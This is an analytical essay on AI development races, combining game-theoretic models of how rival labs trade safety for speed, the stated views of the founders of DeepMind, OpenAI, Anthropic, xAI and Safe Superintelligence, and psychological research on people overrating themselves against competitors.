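If three teams at µ = 1 all have an enmity of 0.4, the risk is 17%. If their enmity doubles to 0.8, the risk rises to 58%, even though no team has become less competent. When every lab believes that only it can be trusted with advanced AI, each has a reason to be less careful.

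*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between states, reaches a similar conclusion with a model that unfolds over time. Two players gradually learn more about a dangerous technology, partly by luck, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a player can wait or deploy, and a player who deploys can choose a more powerful version or a safer one. In this model, higher enmity either raises the risk of disaster or has no effect. The paper suggests that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapons project, but that Russia might.

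The effect of being behind depends on enmity. If enmity is moderate, or the player behind has little chance of winning, that player does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so the race is safer while the gap lasts. If enmity is high and the gap is small enough for the player behind to have a chance, it cuts corners, and the risk falls when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race. Runners far behind give up, and those neck and neck fear being caught cheating, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner.

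A new lab usually starts behind. If its founders think the leader's victory would be catastrophic and they are good enough to have a chance of winning, they are in the position these authors consider most dangerous. A newcomer that overtakes an established lab can put that lab in the same position.

### Whether rivals slow down too

A safer newcomer might do more good if its caution made other labs slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they found that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. A government project that put safety first could have this effect on private firms. A private founder would find it harder to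 convince rivals that she will go slowly, because she also has to convince investors that she can win.

The number of firms also affects whether they expect to gain from achieving AGI. Below a critical number they do, but above it they race even though AGI's expected value to them is negative. Dziuda argues that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar "suicide region" and concludes that a worse potential catastrophe makes it larger. In both explanations, firms need only believe that the race will go on without them, not that they are safer than their rivals.

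Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much rivals would slow down. His model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. In his main case delay lowers the risk, because safety research has more time to build up. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger, by at least

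N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate (how impatient the labs are), κ is how much an earlier finish improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. The first part grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and the second because there are more rivals to take the prize from. With Gan's parameter values, the threshold is 5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four.

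In Gan's model, two racing labs have a 53% risk of catastrophe and three have a 75% risk. Gan took the 75% as an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparisons between risks are more informative than the percentages themselves.

In one of Gan's cases, adding a third lab raises the risk even though that lab shows extreme restraint. It spends only 0.06% of its computing power on capability research, the share that would be best for all three labs if a common rule bound them, and would take 69 months to finish. The other two respond by cutting their own share from 50% to 35%, so by his formula they finish in about 20 months. The total risk is 57%, compared with 75% in a full three-way race and 53% with only two labs.

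Some of that last difference arises because Gan gives each lab half of the total hazard when there are two labs and a third when there are three. If each lab's hazard is instead held at a third, interpolating between his published results puts the two-lab risk at about 55%. On that basis, adding the third lab still raises the risk, but its restraint keeps the increase very small.

Gan's result differs from the table above partly because a safe lab in his model can't protect anyone by finishing first. Its rivals still go on to build their own dangerous systems, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the winner's AI alone determines the outcome.

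In the draft paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) study the cases in between, where part of the risk depends on the losers' precautions. The race generally becomes more dangerous as that part grows, because losers tend to be weaker competitors who have taken fewer precautions, and because each player is tempted to rely on the precautions of others.

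Gan also finds that rivals don't always slow down when one lab does. If *N* labs start out even and one slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each surviving lab is worth without it. With two labs, this condition always holds. With three labs the prize must be worth more than 3 times as much, and with five labs more than 15 times. Below that level, rivals speed up. A cautious lab in a crowded field therefore can't count on the response that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe.

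### What labs know about each other

A lab that cares about safety may publish how capable its models are and press its rivals to do the same. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that such information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, µ = 2 and enmity 1, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. When capabilities are public, the leading team can be careful if it is far ahead, but it cuts corners if it sees that the second team is close.

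Emery and colleagues trace part of this result to the assumption that even a tiny lead guarantees victory. In their two-player model, luck also affects who wins. Publishing capabilities still makes close competitors race harder, but competitors who learn they are far apart race less. The second effect is larger unless small leads are very decisive, so public information is often safer than private.

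Information is also more useful when labs can respond to it. In the original model, each team chooses its safety level once, whereas the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* choose their speed continuously. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin*, if each firm would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, it can be rational for both to keep going until a disaster occurs.

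Sharing research would have a different effect from reporting how capable a model is. Gan calculates that if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the best common rule. In practice, labs would publish with delays and keep some research secret, so part of the incentive to race would remain. One lab publishing its findings while its rivals kept theirs private would not meet these conditions.

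### Safety methods and rules that spread

The basic race models leave out the benefit of rivals adopting a losing lab's safety methods. Gan varies how productive everyone's safety research is, so his figures allow a rough estimate of how much this benefit could matter.

If safety research were 25% more productive and the labs kept racing at the same speed, the risk with three labs would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond to the lower danger by racing faster, so the risk would fall only to 66%. In the cases Gan reports, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. If safety research were 50% more productive, the risk would be 59%, and if it were twice as productive, 44%.

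Suppose a third lab joins two others and races as hard as they do, but also discovers safety methods that all three use. Without the third lab, the risk would have been 53%. The newcomer lowers that risk only if it makes everyone's safety research well over 50% more productive, and doubling that productivity would be enough. This is a demanding condition, but a lab could meet it without winning the race.

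Stafford and colleagues are less optimistic about shared safety methods. In their model, making a powerful technology somewhat safer can lead a player to deploy it instead of a weaker, safer version, which can raise the total risk. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements lower the risk. That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because hostile players would have deployed the dangerous version anyway. A safety discovery may therefore help most when players are already willing to take large risks.

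Developers can copy each other's practices as well as their discoveries. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated a race between developers who always follow safety precautions and developers who never do, with the more successful strategy gaining followers. When unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast and the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but the unsafe ones take over in a short race where all developers are equally connected. Unsafe developers are much less common when a few developers have far more connections than the rest.

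Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that steering a well-chosen minority of developers could be enough to make a race safer, which gives some support to the hope that an influential lab can raise the standards of others. However, in their model a disaster harms only the developers who took the risk. Safe developers keep what they have earned, so the others have a reason to copy them. A worldwide catastrophe would not provide that reason, because safe developers would suffer too.

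A newcomer could also help by making regulation more likely. With Gan's settings, the best rule binding every lab would reduce the risk to 6%. If such a rule had no chance of emerging with only two labs, a third that raced as hard as they did would have to create about a 32% chance of one to offset the risk it added. A more restrained lab would need a smaller chance. Gan does not model how such a rule comes about, so these figures show how much influence the founder would need but not whether she could have it.

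### Labs that disagree about who is safer

Of these models, *Racing to Ruin* comes closest to describing labs that disagree about each other. Each of its two firms suspects that the other may be irrational and never stop. In the version where both would prefer to stop together, low trust makes them race until disaster is certain. At intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. At high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster news of a rival's decision can make things worse at intermediate trust, because each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

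These firms disagree about whether a rival would stop, but not about whose AI is more dangerous. None of the models here covers several labs that each believe they are the safest. Armstrong and colleagues' model can be adapted to this case by letting teams misjudge the danger of their own AI.

If two teams with µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.6 for commercial reasons both judge the danger correctly, the risk is 17%. If they are absolute optimists and underestimate the danger of every team's AI by a fifth, they see less harm in cutting corners, and the true risk rises to 42%. If they are comparative optimists and underestimate only the danger of their own AI by a fifth, it rises to 50%.

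Both kinds of optimist make the same mistake about their own AI, but the comparative optimist has more reason to want to win. The absolute optimist thinks a rival's AI would probably be safe too, so losing seems less bad. This difference disappears when enmity is 1, because a rival's success is then worthless to both. The example is too simple to show how large the effect would be among real labs. It also covers only how carefully labs race, not whether they would accept a joint slowdown. But it gives no reason to expect that wrongly believing one's own AI is safer than rivals' does less harm than wrongly believing AI is safe.

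## What the founders said about the risk and about their rivals

In the entry model, someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can still have good reason to found a lab if she thinks that rivals will build AI anyway and that her lab would be safer than theirs. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence have all commented on at least one of these beliefs. Their earliest statements are the most informative because the founders had less to defend then.

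### DeepMind, 2010

Shane Legg was predicting human-level AI long before he co-founded DeepMind. In 2011 he put the chance of it arriving by 2028 at 50%, and he told TIME that he had first made this prediction more than two decades before the interview. In DeepMind's early days he brought up AGI (AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can) and its risks to see how people reacted. Many found the subject "completely bonkers", and he valued those who were comfortable thinking about it.

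According to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, an interviewer for LessWrong asked Legg in 2011 how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Improve the News' *Shane Legg*, a page on a news aggregator, lists his estimate as 5 to 50% within a year of AGI. That entry is dated 2025 and gives no context, so it is poor evidence of what he believed in 2010. The range is also so wide that he is almost admitting he doesn't know. Still, its lower end is close to the median forecast in the surveys, so the estimate doesn't make him an optimist about AI in general.

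DeepMind's founders had little reason to claim that they were safer than a rival, because hardly anyone else was seriously trying to build AGI. Legg's forecast implies that somebody would eventually succeed. This is a weak form of the belief that AGI is inevitable, because Legg could expect AGI by 2028 and still think that DeepMind would bring the date forward.

DeepMind's leaders have continued to warn about AI's risks. Fortune (2026) reported that Lila Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war.

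### OpenAI, 2015

In the second part of his 2015 blog post on the threat from superhuman AI, Altman asked governments to regulate its development, ideally to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He thanked Dario Amodei, among others, for reading drafts. That June, Altman told a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. According to *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015), he also said that if he were President Obama, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research.

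Altman made the case for a new lab in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, which became public in their later litigation. He had wondered whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He did not explain what was wrong with Google or why a new lab would do better.

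In June Altman sent Musk a plan for a lab that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". The Verge (2026) lists this exchange among the trial exhibits. The two men had also been discussing a public letter on regulation, which Altman suggested holding back until the lab was under way. A founder who hoped that regulation would make the lab unnecessary would have sent the letter first. Altman may have thought that a working lab would give him more authority, but the order he proposed suggests that he saw regulation as an addition to the lab rather than an alternative to it.

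The emails are more specific about DeepMind, which by then belonged to Google. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," Musk wrote in February 2016. He thought its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other OpenAI founders, described Musk as worried that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared the worry, according to the copy of the emails published by Tech Emails.

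In these messages, Musk and his colleagues feared what DeepMind's leaders would do with the power of a working AI, but did not accuse DeepMind of careless engineering. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with that fear has an enmity close to 1, which gives it the most reason to cut corners.

Musk also told his colleagues that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate" competitors. He guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Overestimating rivals is sensible for a company that only wants to win, but a founder who is deciding whether to enter at all will then set *q*, the chance that rivals will succeed without her, too high, which biases her towards entering.

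OpenAI's first answer to concentrated power was to spread AI widely. *Should AI Be Open*, an essay reposted by the Future of Life Institute, compared this to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb. When someone sent Musk the essay in January 2016, Sutskever largely accepted its point. He replied that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, although openness was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes".

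### The promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that was ahead of it. This is the clearest expression of comparative optimism by any of these labs, because it describes a rival that would make OpenAI's own effort unnecessary. The rival had to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and a typical trigger would be a better than even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others build beneficial AGI.

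An absolute optimist would have had no reason to make this promise. It is also hard to enforce, because OpenAI would decide both how close the rival was and whether its values were good enough. In the same document, OpenAI commits to staying at the cutting edge, arguing that advocating policy and safety from outside would not be enough. As long as it succeeded, no rival would get far enough ahead to trigger the clause.

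In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the Charter clause as evidence that the company's structure gave it good incentives. Altman (2026) left the clause out of *Our principles*, writing instead that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, read the omission as the end of the commitment, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, so the company had not openly withdrawn it.

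In the new principles, Altman also describes the danger differently. He called OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing its 2019 language model GPT-2 a "misplaced worry" in retrospect. He still worries about concentrated power, as he did in 2015, and wants AI in as many hands as possible so that no small group of companies controls it, although OpenAI was by then one of the few companies that could.

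Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The 2026 trial could have tested what the founders had intended, but *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on 18 May the jury found only that Musk had sued too late. The verdict did not settle whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's founding mission (Michigan Public, 2026). Each side accused the other of caring more about money than about the public. *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (The Daily Record, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyer reminded jurors how many witnesses had doubted Altman's honesty. The case put many documents on the public record but produced no finding about anyone's motives.

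### Anthropic, 2021

Amodei was OpenAI's vice president for research when he resigned in late 2020 with six senior colleagues. He explained the decision in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The group had found that training AI systems with more computing power and data steadily improved them at all kinds of cognitive tasks. They expected the trend to continue, with huge consequences for the economy and national security, and concluded that the technology had to be built the right way. In his telling, OpenAI's leaders accepted the forecast but did not take the conclusion seriously.

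Amodei said that the years since had been "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. He cited Anthropic's early research on looking inside AI models, its delay in releasing the first version of its chatbot Claude, and its policy of adding safeguards as models become more dangerous. The comparison is flawed as an experiment because the companies have influenced each other. Amodei himself said that other companies had followed Anthropic's lead on the safeguards policy, and Anthropic has sometimes copied them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also competed throughout. Comparing the two can show how they differ, but not how OpenAI would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed, which is what a founder needs to know.

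The company set out its reasons for existing in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its founders expected AI to have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident that it would go well. Nobody, they wrote, knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. They gave no single probability of disaster and instead described three scenarios:

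- In the optimistic one, existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient, and there is very little chance of catastrophe from safety failures.
- In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable, and nobody should build very advanced AI.

Anthropic planned a different role for itself in each scenario. In the pessimistic one, it would gather evidence that safety techniques don't work and would raise the alarm. The founders said they should act as if they might be in the pessimistic scenario until they had enough evidence that they were not.

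In *Core views*, Anthropic's main argument for building frontier models is that safety researchers need them to study, because many serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Vox in 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the lack of experiments on frontier models. In the entry model, this benefit is part of *s*, the risk that a lab removes through its research and influence even if it never wins the race.

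The founders also admitted that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. They wrote that they had to make every effort to prevent this, but they didn't want cautious researchers confined to systems far behind the frontier. They did not estimate the size of either effect. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on *Core views*, Matuschak found the argument unpersuasive because it left out incentives. He wrote that founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate, so a claim that they would resist needed a long justification. He also wanted an explanation of how Anthropic's work would affect other labs.

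Anthropic wrote that it might prefer AI to arrive over centuries instead of years or decades, but that it had to prepare for what it expected, not what it hoped for. It based this expectation largely on the rapid growth in the computing power used for training. Some of its founders had established the scaling laws that justified this growth and had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. They therefore helped create the trend, which gives them unusual expertise about it and also a reason to believe it would have happened anyway. Amodei gave TIME a simpler argument for inevitability in 2024, saying that the technology has simple components and "anyone can build it if they have enough money".

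### xAI, 2023, and Safe Superintelligence, 2024

xAI has the least developed case of the five. Musk incorporated the company in March 2023, the same month in which he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. A comparative optimist who thinks AI inevitable might well do both. So might a businessman who was starting late and needed time to catch up.

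Musk complained that OpenAI had put profit ahead of its mission and failed to prioritise safety. This implies that someone else should do better, but he has also said that his own choice was between watching and taking part. His tone on the risk has also changed. In a 2016 email to his aide Sam Teller, he called AI a double-edged sword and wrote that OpenAI existed to keep it out of any one company's hands. Ten years later, according to Fortune, he was describing a utopian future while other technology leaders warned of danger.

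Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In a short announcement, they called safe superintelligence the most important technical problem of the time and said it was within reach. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to sell nothing until they had built it, so that commercial pressure could not interfere. They did not name a rival, but they described the ordinary life of a company with products as something to avoid, and OpenAI, which Sutskever had just left, was such a company.

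In private, he expressed his distrust of OpenAI's leadership more directly. He had compiled 70 pages of Slack messages to support the allegation that Altman misled the board about internal safety procedures, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in eWeek's *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*. The announcement says that superintelligence can be built soon, but not that others would certainly build it.

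### How Amodei combines the beliefs

Amodei has explained his reasons at greater length than the other founders. The figure of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe dates from 2023, according to EA Crux Project, an anonymous wiki. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argues that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

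This is compatible with his earlier estimate, though it can look like a retreat from it. Someone might believe that advanced AI carries a 2% risk if developers build it carefully and a 40% risk if they don't, and that there is a 60% chance they will be careful. The overall risk would then be 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 40, or about 17%, which is within his range. A person with these beliefs would be alarmed about AI and also confident that it can be built safely. They would have a strong reason to want careful developers at the frontier, because they would think careless ones raise the risk by 38 percentage points.

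Amodei writes that Anthropic's aim was to make the total risk from AI lower than it would have been without the company, which closely matches the entry model. He relies on the race to the top to do this, and denies that the aim means building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. For example, when new employees say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

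His argument therefore depends more on *s*, the influence term, than on being first. He concedes that influence and acceleration go together, because a leading company can pull others upwards with more force but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the strategy has worked despite many mistakes. This implies that the benefit of its influence has outweighed the harm of acceleration, but he does not quantify either effect.

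He then writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because AI offers great benefits, and because he believes it can be built safely. He expresses the inevitability belief when he calls a pause infeasible, but he goes further in calling it undesirable, which means he would want AI built even if everyone could agree not to build it. A founder who cared only about the difference between her lab and its rivals would not have this preference. The remark is also in some tension with Anthropic's call in June for a coordinated pause mechanism, although he did propose slowing development down.

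Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had presented this as a middle way in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. The rival in this argument is no longer the company he left in 2020. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that until the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up, every company able to produce frontier models had been American. The founders already expected AI to matter for national security, so they may have had competition with China in mind, but it can't have been why they left one American company to start another.

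The change of rival matters in practice because OpenAI could in principle have reformed enough to make Anthropic unnecessary, while an authoritarian state, in Amodei's view, could hardly do so. He objects to who would hold the power, not only to how carefully they would build. Musk had the same kind of fear about DeepMind.

Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Under the entry model, Anthropic should also stop if nobody could build AI safely and it had no advantage over its rivals, because it would only be adding to the race. But under the same model, a comparative optimist with a large enough advantage should continue however high both risks were, whereas Amodei's promise would require him to stop. If he means it, he is weighing the absolute level of risk, which a pure comparative optimist would not do.

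It is unclear when the promise would apply, because he names no level of risk or test result that would change his mind. *Core views* had already noted that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic could therefore sincerely intend to stop but discover the reason to do so too late.

### The five labs compared

The table sets out the founders' stated views. Some entries date from years after the founding.

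| Lab | Absolute risk | View of rivals | Inevitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | Legg: 5 to 50% chance of extinction within a year of AGI | Almost no rivals at the time | Implied by Legg's forecast of even odds by 2028 |
| OpenAI (2015) | Altman: probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Google should not be first; DeepMind might create a dictatorship | Altman: almost definitely impossible to stop |
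| Anthropic (2021) | Amodei: 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe (2023), but very small with the right choices (2026) | OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously; later, authoritarian states must not be first | Anyone with enough money can build it; stopping is infeasible |
| xAI (2023) | Musk: a double-edged sword (2016), later a utopian picture (2026) | OpenAI gave up its mission and neglected safety | Musk: AI is happening whether or not he takes part |
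| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | No figure; safety is the most important technical problem | Commercial pressure endangers safety; Altman misled OpenAI's board | Superintelligence is within reach |

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic best fit the pattern of believing that their own lab would be safer than its rivals. DeepMind's founders took the risk seriously but had no rivals to compare themselves with. Musk seems to have started xAI partly because he simply wanted to take part in developing AI.

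The same people appear in several rows. Amodei commented on Altman's warning before OpenAI existed and later worked there for more than four years. Musk and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, and each later started a competitor. Their errors are therefore probably less independent than the unilateralist's curse assumes. OpenAI's founders had meant it to be the responsible alternative to Google, but within nine years people who had helped build it had lost confidence in it and started the three newest labs as alternatives. Either OpenAI's founders were wrong about how safe their lab would be, or it changed under pressure, or the later founders judged it unfairly. The first two explanations suggest that a founder's estimate of her own safety advantage can go out of date quickly.

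### How far to trust the statements

The belief that their lab was safer than its rivals helped OpenAI's founders hire, whether or not it was true. Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. A few weeks earlier, Brockman had written that the message most needed to appeal to researchers, or at least to the ones they wanted to hire. When DeepMind prepared to make large counteroffers to the new recruits, Altman reported that everyone felt great and that people were saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side.

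The private emails are better evidence than the announcements. The drafts of the launch text promise to benefit humanity and don't mention Google, but in private the founders discussed being first and beating DeepMind. Altman's email of May 2015, though, was also a pitch to a rich man who feared what Google might do. The record is also selective, because the emails became public through a lawsuit between the correspondents and because OpenAI chose to publish some in its own defence. No comparable set of private messages from Anthropic's founding is public.

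Anthropic's founders also had to raise money. Vox reported that in a leaked 2023 pitch deck, Anthropic sought up to $5 billion and promised models that could "begin to automate large portions of the economy". Vox observed that the claim that safety research requires billions of dollars could seem more than a little self-serving. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, answered that the company tells investors it may not suit them if they care only about returns. Her answer offers some reassurance about what investors have been told, but it doesn't show what the company will feel able to refuse them after accepting billions of dollars.

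Accounts of why Amodei left OpenAI have become harsher over time. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted to build a more trusted model. In 2024 he declined to tell TIME whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI, though one person who had spoken to him at the time said he distrusted Altman and Brockman. He also denied casting Anthropic as the good guys and its rivals as the bad ones. In 2025 he said that OpenAI's leaders had not taken safety seriously. By June 2026 he was citing distrust and dishonesty, according to *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg interview. He may have been diplomatic at first and more candid later, or six years of competition may have made the original disagreement look clearer than it was.

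Statements that weaken the speaker's own case deserve more trust. Altman's warnings in early 2015 came before he had an AI company to promote. In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that its work on AI might bias it toward expecting rapid progress, and Amodei helped his critics by admitting that leading the field accelerates it. A warning of catastrophe is harder to classify, because it invites regulation but also signals to investors and recruits that the product is powerful.

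These statements are good evidence that several founders saw a serious danger when they began, and fair evidence that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their own lab would handle it better than the lab they distrusted. The statements are much weaker evidence of how much better they expected it to be. The decision to start a lab depends on how much safer the new lab would be and how much it would speed up the race. Legg and Amodei have put numbers on the danger, but the founding statements include no estimate of either quantity.

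## Experiments on how people rate themselves against competitors

The founders gave no figures for how much safer their own lab would be, but psychologists and economists have tested, mostly on students and online volunteers, how well people compare themselves with others. They found that people overrate themselves relative to others at some tasks and underrate themselves at different ones, so how the findings apply to the founders depends on which kind of task running a safe AI lab resembles.

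### Overestimation and overplacement

Researchers long used the word *overconfidence* for several different errors. Moore and Healy set out to separate them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). *Overestimation* is thinking one's performance is better than it is, as when a student believes she answered five questions correctly but only got three right. *Overplacement* is rating oneself higher relative to others than the facts warrant, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her.

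The two errors can go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy start from the fact that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. People therefore rely on what they expected beforehand, and more so when judging others.

Suppose a student expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it turns out to be very hard and she gets 1. Before she sees the answers, she has only a vague impression of how badly it went, so she guesses 2. She then has to guess how everyone else did. A low score could mean that the quiz was hard, in which case others did badly too, or that she did unusually badly. In Moore and Healy's model, her estimate of another person's score is

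β × (score she expected beforehand) + (1 − β) × (her estimate of her own score)

where β is larger when people differ more in ability and smaller when quizzes differ more in difficulty. If the two vary equally, β is one half, and she expects others to get 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5. She has overestimated her own score by a point, yet she places herself 1.5 points below people who may also have got 1.

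Moore and Healy tested the theory on 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University, who each took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. After each quiz, participants estimated their own score and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more money for accurate estimates, which gave them a reason not to flatter themselves. The table gives the averages in points, with the overplacement figures corrected for any real difference between the two people's scores.

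| Quiz | Actual score | Own estimate | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On the hard quizzes, participants thought they had scored twice as much as they had, but they still placed themselves well below the other person. Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement had a correlation of −0.64, so quizzes that produced more of one tended to produce less of the other. Participants learned their own true score and the other person's after each round, but their errors did not shrink with practice.

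AI safety looks like a hard quiz. Anthropic's founders wrote that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems reliably harmless. If difficulty were the only influence, founders would be expected to overestimate how safe their own AI will be but still suspect that other labs are doing better. Difficulty can therefore help explain why founders might be too optimistic about their own AI, but not why they think their lab is safer than its rivals.

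### Rare dangers

For rare harms, the same theory instead predicts that people will overestimate their own risk and still think they are safer than their peers. Avoiding an unlikely misfortune is an easy task, since most people manage it. Suppose everyone's true risk of some disease is 1%, but people expected it to be about 10%. Someone who has learned a little about her own health might put her risk at 4%. With β at one half, she would put other people's risk at 7%.

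Moore and Healy list several surveys in which smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer but believe they are at less risk than other smokers, and women do the same with breast cancer. So people who think a danger is high can still overrate their own position. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic similarly believe that AI is very dangerous and that their own lab is safer than its rivals.

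If AI is less dangerous than the founders expected, the theory predicts that they will think their own lab is safer than its rivals, even when all the labs are alike. If AI is more dangerous than they expected, it predicts that they will think their own lab is less safe. Nobody knows the true risk, so we can't tell from the theory which error to expect.

In Neil Weinstein's classic 1980 study of *unrealistic optimism*, 258 college students compared their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated themselves as more likely than their classmates to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. The effect was stronger for events people thought they could control, and founders believe they can control how their own lab behaves.

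Moore and Healy point out a statistical problem with comparisons of this kind, which is that a majority can be better than the average, though not better than the median. If 5 people in 100 have a 50% risk of an accident and the other 95 have a 1% risk, the average risk is about 3.5%, and the 95 are right to say that theirs is lower. In the same way, several labs can each be safer than the average of their rivals. Moore and Healy's experiment largely avoids this problem because it compared each participant's beliefs with two actual scores.

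### Moral comparisons

A founder who calls her lab safer may mean that its engineers are better at controlling AI, or that its leaders will behave better, for example by delaying a product that fails a test. The founders' statements were mostly about behaviour, such as what DeepMind's leaders would do with power, so the research on moral comparisons is more relevant to these statements than the research on quizzes.

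Tappin and McKay (2017, *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*) had 270 adults rate themselves and the average person on morality, agency (traits such as competence) and sociability. They recruited the participants online and used 30 traits (Jacobs, *We Are Absurdly Confident of Our Superiority*). Most people rated themselves above average, but Tappin and McKay did not count all of that as error. For example, someone who knows that her IQ is 140 is right to think herself unusual (British Psychological Society, 2016).

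To isolate the irrational part, the researchers looked at how much a person should have inferred about others from her view of herself. Suppose almost everyone rates their own honesty at 8 out of 10. Someone who gives herself 8 has good evidence that a typical person would do the same. If she gives the average person 5, she has ignored that evidence. By this measure, virtually everyone in the sample irrationally inflated their moral qualities, and the inflation was larger for morality than for agency or sociability. Moral inflation was also unrelated to self-esteem, which is evidence against the idea that people think this way to feel good about themselves.

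The method compares self-ratings only with other self-ratings, not with conduct, so it would count a person who really is more honest than most as deluded. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* concedes that self-ratings may not reflect true character, but argues that people can define moral behaviour in so many ways that most have about equal grounds for thinking well of themselves.

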